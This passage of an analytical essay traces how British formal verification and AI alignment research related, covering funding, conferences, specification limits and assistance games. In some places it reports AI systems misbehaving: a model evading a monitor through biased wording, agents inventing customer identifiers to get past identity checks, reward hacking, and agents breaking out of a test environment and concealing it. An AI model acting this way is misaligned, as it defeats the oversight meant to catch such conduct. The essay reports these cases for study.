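The nearest British equivalent is *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Huang, Kroening and colleagues at Liverpool, Oxford, Lancaster, Queen's University Belfast and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their 2020 revision covers 202 papers. They cite *Concrete Problems* for the point that a safety-critical network should recognise inputs unlike its training data. They also cite Steinhardt's work on certified defences and Chris Olah's on visualising what neurons respond to, so they knew other research by two of the six *Concrete Problems* authors.

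However, the survey has no section on reward hacking, side effects or oversight. Huang and colleagues define trustworthiness as certification plus explanation, by analogy with cars and aircraft, where a regulator approves the product in advance and investigators must be able to explain any unexpected behaviour afterwards. Adversarial examples fit easily into that scheme, but reward hacking fits less easily because the requirement itself is at fault.

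Fisher and colleagues draw a similar line in their 2020 certification framework. They call a software system reliable if it "makes good decisions in all situations", but they leave the question of what makes a decision good outside the paper's scope, noting that psychologists and philosophers have studied it widely. Alignment researchers treat a version of that question as technical, asking how a system can learn from people's examples and judgements what they would count as good.

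On the alignment side, *ARCHES* came closest to the British work. Critch and Krueger examine 29 research directions for their potential to prevent human extinction, the third of which is formal verification of machine learning. They argue that testing alone cannot be enough for very powerful systems, because nobody would want to learn by experiment whether a system will overthrow human society. They cite two papers from Lomuscio's group at Imperial, one from the London company DeepMind, and CakeML, a verified compiler that researchers at Cambridge, Kent and elsewhere built for a descendant of Milner's language ML.

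Kwiatkowska, Michael Fisher and Abate do not appear in their references. *ARCHES* cites the Stanford constraint solver for neural networks but not DLV, although both were published at the 2017 Computer Aided Verification conference. The omissions seem more likely to come from reading only some of the literature than from refusing to read it.

Critch and Krueger also suggest keeping some formal specifications secret from a system's developers, so that those specifications remain an independent test. Otherwise developers may fix only the problems that the published checks detect. York's AMLAS guidance applied the same idea to verification data a year later.

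Comparing the five problems with British verification research reveals more common ground than the references do.

| Problem in *Concrete Problems* | Closest British verification work |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Clauses such as "never touch the stairs", one for each hazard the designer lists |
| Reward hacking | Rewards that a program derives from a temporal-logic formula |
| Scalable oversight | No close counterpart |
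| Safe exploration | Shields, which Oxford researchers extended to agents that cannot observe everything |
| Distributional shift | Run-time monitors, and AMLAS's checks on training data |

The gap in the third row matters most for language models, whose work people often cannot easily check.

### What a review of 383 papers can measure

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) takes a wider view of the literature. Balint Gyevnar, of Edinburgh, had worked on the GRIT driving system. He and Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote in response to people increasingly treating AI safety as preventing existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They feared that this excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons.

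On 1 November 2023 the researchers searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and refer to some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*, added 117. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, the researchers kept 383, or 14 per cent.

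Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The largest group was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, followed by lack of monitoring and misspecified systems. The smallest was "undesirable behaviour", which includes agents that bypass their reward signal or resist correction. Goals that conflict with human preferences came under lack of control enforcement, a middle-sized group. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and extends the ordinary practice of making technology safe.

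About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, some using Lyapunov functions, but often included no experiments. Far more papers tested their algorithms, though frequently without providing guarantees. The division between proof and experiment therefore exists in AI safety generally, including British verification research.

The review is weaker evidence on whether the two fields were connected. A search for "robust" returns many papers about noisy data, so some of the breadth comes from the search terms. The search also missed relevant work, including the 2020 certification framework, because its title, abstract and keywords contain no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The reviewers also removed papers whose results applied only to a very particular field, a rule that could exclude much of the work on aircraft and nuclear robots.

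On the alignment side, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers publish and argue, and included only the preprints they reached through references. They acknowledge these limits. Their map shows which topics are near each other, but two researchers whose papers are adjacent on it may not have heard of each other.

### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

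Several researchers have argued for a version of the view that AI safety is a kind of safety engineering, which would mean that British verification research had been part of the field all along. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the problems from *Concrete Problems* with real cases and looked for aspects the original framework had neglected. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that a systems approach borrowed from safety engineering could unite researchers working on present harms with those working on extreme risks.

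Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, accept that engineering has lessons for AI but reject defining AI safety as safety engineering. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely they are, and recommend ways to reduce them. This description covers work on robustness and on badly chosen rewards, but not philosophical arguments about which goals an advanced AI might adopt, or proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition is a bad one because it excludes some work that aims to reduce harm from AI.

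They object equally to defining AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems. They define it as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include both a proof about a nuclear inspection robot and a theory of deceptive language models.

An engineer might reply that methods matter most, because researchers in a field that accepts every well-meant project have no way to tell good evidence from bad, while safety engineers have decades of practice at it. This argument is stronger for requiring engineering standards when a system is about to go into use than for excluding people who study hazards that nobody yet knows how to test for.

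The definition of AI safety also affects what "separate" means. Most British verification research falls outside the catastrophe definition, which makes the two fields separate by definition. Under the broader definition, both groups worked in a single field but mostly did not read each other's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult.

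### People and workshops that crossed over

The clearest counterexample comes from the group around Alessandro Abate at Oxford. Joar Skalse, one of Abate's doctoral students, worked on the theory of reward hacking. In 2022 Skalse and three colleagues, including David Krueger, the second author of *ARCHES*, published a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its value under the reward the designer wrote down. The written reward is hackable if there are two policies with

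$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi),$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score while making the outcome worse.

Suppose an hour of a robot's mopping is really worth 2, an hour of dusting 1 and an idle hour 0, but the designer gives mopping a score of 3. The written reward still ranks the three activities correctly, but it can misrank mixtures of them. A robot that always dusts is worth 1 and scores 1, while one that mops 40 per cent of the time and idles for the rest is worth only 0.8 but scores 1.2. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when an agent can mix behaviours freely, two rewards will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank every policy identically or one of them treats all policies alike.

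The proof uses Markov decision processes, as PRISM does, and addresses one of the five concrete problems. In 2023 Skalse and Abate published further work on learning rewards from human behaviour, including a paper with Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Lewis Hammond, another of Abate's doctoral students, wrote on reinforcement learning with temporal-logic specifications and became research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity concerned with how advanced AI systems will interact with each other and with people.

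Ramana Kumar moved from formal verification to safe autonomy research. He worked on CakeML at Cambridge, then joined DeepMind and co-wrote a 2018 paper on penalising side effects.

DeepMind employed researchers of both kinds. In 2018 its safety team divided the subject into specification (does the system's purpose match what people want?), robustness (does it stay safe when conditions change?) and assurance (can people monitor and control it?). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh later based their eight types of risk on a DeepMind scheme. Other DeepMind researchers, led by Pushmeet Kohli, developed verifiers and ways to train networks so that they are easier to verify. Rudy Bunel, who had worked with Kohli on the Oxford research into branch and bound, co-wrote a 2019 paper on such training.

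Shared workshops followed in 2019, with the first SafeAI workshop at AAAI and the first AISafety workshop at IJCAI, two of the main AI conferences. Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped to organise both. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, helped to organise AISafety.

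These examples show that the two fields were not completely separate after about 2018, but most of the examples are individual careers or annual meetings. No British department had a large research programme in which verification and alignment researchers worked on the same systems, and the Oxford papers on reward hacking appeared near the end of the period.

### Who paid for the research

British public money for this kind of verification went largely to work on machines meant for practical use. In 2017 the government announced £93 million for robots in hazardous places. Part of it paid for four university research hubs, one for offshore energy (ORCA), two for nuclear sites and one for space. In 2020 UK Research and Innovation, the body that distributes most public research money, began the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, with projects on subjects such as verifiability,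 resilience and public trust.

The acknowledgements in the neural network survey fit this pattern. Huang and colleagues thank the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funded ORCA, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which funded a project to measure how thoroughly tests cover an AI system. The Ministry of Defence sponsored part of the work.

Alignment relied much more on philanthropists and AI companies. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start Russell's centre at Berkeley and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

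This could easily keep researchers in the two fields apart. A researcher with a grant for nuclear robots has to deliver a safer nuclear robot, and a partner in the nuclear industry will ask about radiation and falling pipes long before asking about reward hacking.

But funding was less neatly divided than this suggests. Kwiatkowska held two large grants from the European Research Council, which pays for basic research and does not require an industrial customer. Verification researchers could also seek philanthropic money from at least one source, the Future of Life Institute. Its first round of AI safety grants, in 2015, supported work at Carnegie Mellon on verifying machines controlled by AI, and a project by Kumar at Cambridge on using formal verification to study systems that reason about themselves. That same year, Russell and two colleagues published a set of research priorities that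 included verification under its own heading.

Funding better explains which systems researchers verified than what they read, because they needed no extra funding to cite a paper on reward hacking in a study of robots.

### Conferences and forums

Verification researchers mostly published at conferences on formal methods (such as Computer Aided Verification), software engineering and agents. Many alignment researchers preferred machine learning conferences, preprints and the two web forums. A reader who followed one set of outlets could easily miss work published in the other.

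British academics also had little to gain from posting on the forums. Part of a department's public funding depends on the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic national assessment for which computer scientists mainly submit journal and conference papers. A forum post would count for little in that assessment, even if it started an important discussion.

This explanation is weaker for the later years. By 2018 Huang, Ruan and Kwiatkowska were publishing at IJCAI, and the Oxford work on branch and bound appeared at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Nearly all of these papers were free online. Critch and Krueger found one of the Imperial papers at a specialist conference on knowledge representation and the other as a preprint.

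The two fields published in different outlets partly because they were already separate. Researchers publish where they expect interested readers, and a formal methods conference has reviewers who can check a proof. The different outlets probably helped to keep the fields apart once they had formed, but researchers in one field could easily find the other's work online.

### The training centre at King's and Imperial

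In 2019 King's College London and Imperial opened the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, one of 16 AI training centres that UK Research and Innovation supported that year. It concentrates on symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit models and rules that a person can read and a verifier can check. Symbolic AI in this sense includes Gwendolen agents but not large language models.

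Britain's main doctoral programme with "safe" AI in its name began in the year OpenAI released GPT-2, but it was founded around a different kind of system. That choice of subject gave students who might have brought verification to language models an incentive to work on something else.

However, the centre opened three years after *Concrete Problems*, when the gap was already visible, so it cannot have caused the gap. It also let its students work on more than symbolic systems. Francis Rhys Ward, a doctoral student there, published a formal definition of deception in 2023 with Francesco Belardinelli and Francesca Toni of Imperial and Tom Everitt of DeepMind. Belardinelli's background is in verifying multi-agent systems. Under their definition, one agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other to believe the statement, the statement is false, and the deceiver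 does not believe it. They tested the definition on both reinforcement learning agents and language models.

### Attitudes to existential risk

Some prominent British researchers were openly sceptical that AI could threaten humanity. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wrote in the Observer in 2014 that AI would become a danger only if people built one equal to a human, it understood how it works, it improved itself until it was superintelligent, it began to consume resources, and people then failed to switch it off. He considered this improbable, though not impossible. Michael Wooldridge, who headed Oxford's computer science department for several years, was similarly doubtful in *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), and thought the more immediate effects of AI deserved the attention.

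In July 2023 the British Computer Society published an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, that called AI a force for good rather than an existential threat. The letter was partly a reply to a statement that the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco had published two months earlier. That statement, signed by the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

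Critch and Krueger's argument does not depend on most of Winfield's chain. They consider a system dangerous if its effects are large and people can no longer stop them. This could be true of a system that has much narrower abilities than people and cannot improve itself. On this view only the last links in the chain matter, and the off switch looks less dependable than it did in 2014, because AI agents broke out of a test environment in summer 2026 and tried to conceal it.

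Machine learning researchers in general were divided as well. Critch and Krueger quote a 2016 survey of authors at two leading conferences, in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. About 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12 per cent wanted less.

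There is some testimony that scepticism kept British researchers away from alignment. Critch and Krueger suggest that alignment's association with science fiction deterred some academics, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe researchers working on practical safety who feel shut out by talk of extinction. Neither pair measured how many people changed their research as a result.

The main difficulty is that a sceptic could accept all of *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided superintelligence, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully. A cleaning robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing mess is a problem for its manufacturer whether or not AI ever threatens humanity.

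The sceptics' work supports this. Wooldridge was one of Hammond's doctoral supervisors, and Winfield worked with Dennis and Fisher on verifying robots that use the consequence engine. Their doubts may have discouraged them from calling their research "AI safety" or joining groups devoted to existential risk, but they evidently still studied how machines with badly chosen goals behave.

### The same divide in the United States

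The United States had no equivalent of the Research Excellence Framework or of the training centre in symbolic AI at King's and Imperial, and different bodies funded its research. If British institutions had caused the divide, American researchers in the two fields should have been noticeably closer together than British ones.

The two fields were also separate in the United States in 2016. *Concrete Problems* had authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, but it gave American verification only one short paragraph near the end, alongside other communities doing related work. In the same month, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry of Berkeley published *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a separate agenda for applying formal methods to AI. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, was also at Berkeley then.

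As in Britain, some individuals moved between the two fields. Steinhardt had done so before 2016, and Sastry helped write a 2017 paper on aligning a robot's goals with a person's. Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, who helped develop the Stanford constraint solver, became directors of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, where formal methods are a large part of the research. The term "AI safety" could therefore mean verification at one Californian university and alignment at another.

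This comparison can only rule out causes that were specific to Britain. It is strong evidence against the national research assessment as a cause, and against the training centre, which came too late anyway. It is weaker evidence against funding, because American verification also depended on funders who had machines to approve. The Federal Aviation Administration and Intel supported the Stanford solver, and the military research agency DARPA began a programme on assured autonomy in 2017. These funders had much the same needs as the British ones. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy started a joint $20 million programme on safe learning systems, which suggests that both had noticed a gap that neither was filling alone.

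American researchers used the same international conferences and forums, so the comparison with them is also little evidence about the effect of outlets. *Concrete Problems*, an American paper, was far from the Carnegie Mellon group's work, but that distance did not require a disagreement about the risk of extinction.

Funding is the best-supported institutional explanation for the gap between the two fields. In both countries, customers with aircraft, reactors and vehicles led verification researchers to work on bounded machines, and separate publication outlets then made it easier for the fields to stay apart. Scepticism about existential risk probably affected what researchers called their work and whom they allied with more than what they studied.

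These remaining explanations are also incomplete, because most of the obstacles were absent at DeepMind. Its verification and alignment researchers published at the same machine learning conferences and worked for a company whose founders took existential risk seriously. They sometimes collaborated. In 2018, Kohli co-wrote a paper with Jan Leike and Shane Legg, two of the company's leading alignment researchers, on sharing control of a model. But DeepMind's best-known papers on verifying networks had almost entirely different authors from its best-known papers on learning what people want. The verification researchers started with a property to prove, while the alignment researchers were trying to find out what the property should be.

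## The argument that safe behaviour cannot be specified

The two fields may also have had a good intellectual reason to stay apart. The argument is that verification needs a formal specification, and nobody can write one for the safe behaviour of a general-purpose model, so verification cannot deliver alignment. Paul Christiano has taken a similar view. He thought that working out what contract a system should satisfy was relevant to alignment, but was less excited about better ways to prove that the system satisfies it.

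The argument uses "specification" in two senses, and no single sense makes both premises true. The first premise is true if any precise statement counts, however little it covers. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, an American company that verifies software for clients, gives the example of the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language will not make memory errors, without any information about what the program is for. The second premise is plausible only if a specification has to be complete, because partial ones such as "this agent never writes outside this folder" are easy to write.

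A weaker conclusion still holds, that no proof can currently establish that a general-purpose model is aligned as a whole. How useful verification can still be depends on how much of safe behaviour people can specify.

### A robot arm, an office agent and a deceptive assistant

In 2021, alignment researchers distinguished three cases. Safety is formally specifiable if someone can write it down precisely enough for a program to check. It is informally specifiable if someone can express it in mathematics or philosophy but cannot turn that into a check. It is nonspecifiable if nobody will ever write it down. Verification tools apply only to the first case. Hardly anyone seemed to expect safety as a whole to belong there, but individual requirements vary more in which case they fit.

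Suppose a robot arm moves in a horizontal plane and must not reach more than 1.2 metres in front of its base, because people work beyond that line. Its upper section is 1 metre long and its lower section 0.5 metres. The elbow cannot cross the line, so the arm stays out of the zone as long as its tip does. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles of the two joints, the requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\cos\theta_1 + 0.5\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2) \le 1.2\big).$$

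The arm already measures both angles. The engineer can still make a mistake, such as forgetting that the arm will hold a rod that sticks out another 0.3 metres, in which case 0.5 should be 0.8. But nobody will argue about the correction once someone notices the mistake.

"The agent sends no file outside the company" is harder. A first attempt might be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{send\_file} \wedge \textit{external}),$$

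which a program can check by comparing each recipient with a list of company addresses. This is too strict, because the agent can no longer send a customer an invoice. It is also too weak, because the agent can paste a file's contents into an email, or save the file in a folder that an outside contractor can read.

Computer security researchers have an exact requirement that closes those gaps, called noninterference. Two runs of a system that differ only in their confidential data must look identical from outside. This rules out pasting and paraphrasing, but it also stops the agent from telling a customer a price taken from a confidential file. The company therefore has to decide which disclosures to allow. Each decision is easy to formalise once made, but there may be hundreds, and some will need to change when the company hires its next contractor.

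The requirement "the assistant does not deceive the user" is easy to write as the formula $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{deceives}$, but a checker cannot determine when *deceives* is true. Definitions of deception do exist. Ward and colleagues published a mathematical one in 2023, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines deceit as output that misrepresents what the system knows, where the system intends both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. But these definitions refer to what a system believes or knows and what it intends.

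In a Gwendolen agent, beliefs are entries in a list. For any particular statement $p$, a model checker could therefore test a requirement against lying,

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(\textit{tells}(p) \wedge \mathrm{B}\,\neg p\big),$$

which says that the agent never tells the user $p$ while believing that $p$ is false. A language model has no such list. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is difficult at best to establish a current model's beliefs and goals, and that there may be no definite answer.

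One of their examples is a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The summaries could be the same either way, but only planned concealment would count as strategic deception.

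Researchers can therefore specify deception formally for a Gwendolen agent, but at present only informally for a language model. They could specify it formally for a language model too if they found a reliable way to read a network's beliefs and intentions from its internal values.

### Most software has no specification either

Galois applies the second premise to most ordinary software, although verification engineers might be expected to reject it. The field's main successes are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small core programs of some operating systems), which have clear boundaries and behaviour that designers and users agree on. Galois suggests that once such behaviour has been specified, verifying the system is expensive but feasible. A web browser or word processor has no such specification, and Galois doubts that anyone could write a coherent one.

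Even the PDF document format proved hard to specify, although it has a published standard and many working readers. Galois spent several years on the problem in a project for DARPA. People blame the software when a document won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty documents, each in a slightly different way. The researchers could not say whether most of the PDFs in a large collection of real documents were good or bad. Their final specification matched neither what existing readers do nor what the researchers thought readers should do.

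Galois also describes clients who, when asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, reply that they have never thought about it, since the system worked without anyone deciding. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that even the developers of seL4, a well-known verified microkernel, had to revise its specification extensively before it matched the behaviour they intended.

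This supports the second premise, since a general-purpose model is surely harder to specify than a PDF reader. But it undermines the conclusion that verification has nothing to offer, because Chrome and Firefox both contain verified cryptographic code even though nobody can specify a whole browser.

AI companies do write specifications for their models, but in ordinary language. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve leading models gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests.

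The researchers then asked three models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, partly because they interpreted the same principles differently. Where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed the check in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. Some of these failures occurred because principles contradicted each other, so no answer could satisfy them all. A person applying such a specification has to decide which principle matters more, but a theorem prover would reject it as inconsistent.

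A philosophical version of the second premise holds that better drafting will not solve this. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that facts about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose, that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, and that AI systems change the world their specifications were written for. For example, a designer may define consent as explicit approval, but an assistant may then learn to win people's trust, and they may approve things they would otherwise have refused.

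Spizzirri's argument applies only to specifications that stop changing in response to what they govern. Fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor. When a specification does change, engineers can verify the system again after each revision. However, a proof based on last year's definition of consent doesn't help if nobody has noticed that the definition no longer works.

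### What partial specifications can exclude

Stuart Russell, a prominent advocate of proving AI systems safe, accepts part of the second premise. In *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) called safety "too general a property to define", because it depends on context and culture. He proposed instead requiring developers to prove that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. These acts are clearly unsafe wherever the exact boundary lies.

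Still, some red lines are easier to formalise than others. A company can list the computers an agent may contact and block all others. Advice on biological weapons is harder to define because much of the information also appears in textbooks and vaccine research.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticises a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove each sequence safe for humans before making it. Biologists do not know what much of the human body's genetic material does, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would take a thousand years of progress. A machine can still refuse any sequence that matches a list of known pathogens, although this check would miss new ones.

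The usual approach for language model agents is to check each action against written rules just before the agent takes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Manchester, covers 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce rules for such agents. One system, Agent-C, checks rules about the order of actions, for example that an agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an account. It makes the model replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. With GPT-5, this raised rule compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

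In another study in the review, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked them, they invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. The agents used two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues give both this finding and the claim of perfect compliance their lowest rating for certainty. Still, an office agent that cannot attach a file may try pasting its contents instead, so people who write partial specifications need to anticipate workarounds.

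### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Russell's main proposal tries to avoid the need to write down what people want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Russell calls the resulting interaction between machine and person an assistance game, in which the machine works for the person's payoff without knowing exactly what that payoff is.

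Take the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems*, holding a stack of old papers. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner needs them, in which case it is worth −10. Throwing them away has an expected value of $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$, and leaving them has a value of 0. If the robot asks, and the owner always answers correctly, the expected value is $0.6\times10=6$. In general, if $U$ is the unknown value of an action to the owner,

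$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0),$$

so a robot that wants what the owner wants never expects to lose by letting the owner decide. The same reasoning gives it a reason to let the owner switch it off. A robot that was certain the papers were rubbish would see no benefit in asking.

The calculation assumes that the owner answers correctly and that asking takes none of the owner's time or attention. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $q$, asking is worth $6-10q$, so the robot does better by throwing the papers away without asking once $q$ exceeds 0.4. The same is true if the time and attention each question takes are worth more than 4. This is the scalable oversight problem from *Concrete Problems*.

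Russell hopes that a machine that solves an assistance game will leave people happy with the result, and thinks this can be proved "under certain assumptions". The specification problem reappears in those assumptions, because someone still has to specify how a person's behaviour reveals their preferences, even if nobody has to list them. If the robot assumes that its owner considers every question carefully, but the owner says yes to everything when tired, the robot can follow its model perfectly and still throw away papers the owner wanted to keep.

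Russell lists several open problems of this kind, including irrational behaviour, conflicts between people, and machines that satisfy people's preferences by changing them. Researchers have built assistance-game players for Minecraft, but Russell said in 2024 that they were still some way from replacing chatbots.

Spizzirri objects that the proposal assumes people have a utility function, which puts every outcome on a single scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but drops part of that assumption. According to the paper, a robot needs explicit uncertainty about a person's preferences to remain under that person's supervision if the person is not perfectly rational. The paper also points out that current training methods often force people to choose between two answers, even if they have no preference.

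In the 2021 terminology, Russell's proposal is a candidate for informally specifiable safety. It defines beneficial behaviour mathematically, but no program can check that a large language model meets the definition. The mathematics is nevertheless familiar to verification researchers. An assistance game is a decision problem in which the person's preferences are a hidden part of the state, like the condition of a glass door that a robot cannot see. Tools such as PRISM can analyse small models of this kind.

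### Specifications drafted by language models

Another reply is that language models can write the specifications. Dantas and colleagues found that models usually got the syntax right, forming over 90 per cent of temporal-logic formulas correctly, but were much worse at capturing meaning. Their main figures for meaning come from a single benchmark, Planetarium, in which a model translates descriptions of simple planning problems into a standard planning language. GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations described the right problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. If a model is told that the red block should end up on the blue one and writes the reverse, a planner will accept the translation and produce a valid plan for the wrong arrangement.

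Those figures are already old. The table adds newer results, though the tasks and standards of judging differ.

| Task | Model | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple planning problems | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
| 15 software requirements, into temporal logic | GPT-5.2 | 83% |
| 227 university mathematics statements, into the proof language Lean | GPT-5.2 | 21% |
| The same 227 statements | GPT-6 Astra | 83% |

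The temporal-logic result comes from Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. The six models they tested did worst on rules about permission and exclusion. One such rule allows a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula said that the override is permitted whenever neither condition holds, and said nothing about when they do. For the office agent, the same mistake would turn "may send files, except outside the company" into

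$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\textit{external} \rightarrow \textit{permitted}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbf{G}\,(\textit{external} \rightarrow \neg\textit{permitted}).$$

An agent that may send every file to everyone satisfies the formula on the left. On average, the models got the override rule right in 17 per cent of attempts.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports the Lean results. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 83 per cent, which probably understates the newer models' ability. The judge rejected 54 syntactically valid translations by the two models with that score, but an automated review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only four of them as translation errors. The researchers had tested this review method against human judgements, although Claude was partly reviewing its own translations. Translation is therefore becoming a minor obstacle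 where the original sentence has an exact meaning, as a textbook theorem usually does. These results are weak evidence about translating "does not deceive the user", which has no exact meaning to preserve.

Someone still has to check the draft specifications, because code can be proved to meet a specification that is wrong. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. One part of the paper's test set contains 182 mismatches between a specification and the stated requirement, and the code passes verification in every case.

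Their tool has one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original request, so that it cannot simply repeat it. A second model compares the translation with the request. The tool's score, the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of wrong ones it caught, was 88 to 93 per cent, depending on the formal language. A single model that saw both the request and the specification scored 80 to 84 per cent.

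Testing a specification on examples can also miss errors. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every incorrect one in their tests. However, its precondition excluded every input the program needed to handle. In Hoare's notation, it resembles $\{\textit{false}\}\,C\,\{Q\}$, which is true of any program because its precondition is never met.

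These checks compare a specification with a request, but they cannot show that the request was what the person needed. A client who has never considered a situation cannot confirm that a formula handles it correctly. People can use a language model to identify such situations and the consequences of each choice, which would make human audits more useful. But as Galois points out, even Claude cannot determine what people should want.

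### How much of the separation this justifies

The argument gives alignment researchers a good reason not to wait for verification. Someone has to find out what people want from a general-purpose model, and a better model checker will not do that. The argument also explains why verification researchers preferred reactors and aircraft, whose hazards engineers can list.

Specifying what people want and proving that a system does it are two parts of one problem, so this argument does not justify ignoring the other field's work. Verification researchers already do both on a smaller scale. Webster and colleagues interviewed people about airmanship before writing formulas for an unmanned aircraft, and Fisher and colleagues found "be transparent" as hard to formalise as alignment researchers would. The office agent likewise needs someone to work out which releases of information the company would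 accept and someone to prove that the software allows no others.

Specifying deception also requires connecting "believes" and "intends" to something measurable inside a network, which neither field has finished doing. Verification researchers already have a logic for beliefs, but their tools cannot yet apply it to a language model.

The argument also does not fully explain what happened. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues said that verification was often infeasible for modern machine learning, an objection that would apply even if the specification were perfect.

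## The arguments from scale and from imperfect models of the world

Even if a company had a complete specification for its language model, it would still have to prove that the network meets it, which Hatfield-Dodds considers hopeless. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and has maintained Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use, but said in the talk that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are completely intractable to reason about.

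### The argument from scale

The argument from scale has two premises: verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than a general-purpose model, and alignment depends on how the whole network behaves. If both are true, verification cannot establish alignment.

The first premise is true by a wide margin. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest model with downloadable weights, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The company's own description, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as VGG16, the largest network in VNN-COMP. The model activates only 104 billion of them at a time, which is still 750 times as many as VGG16 has.

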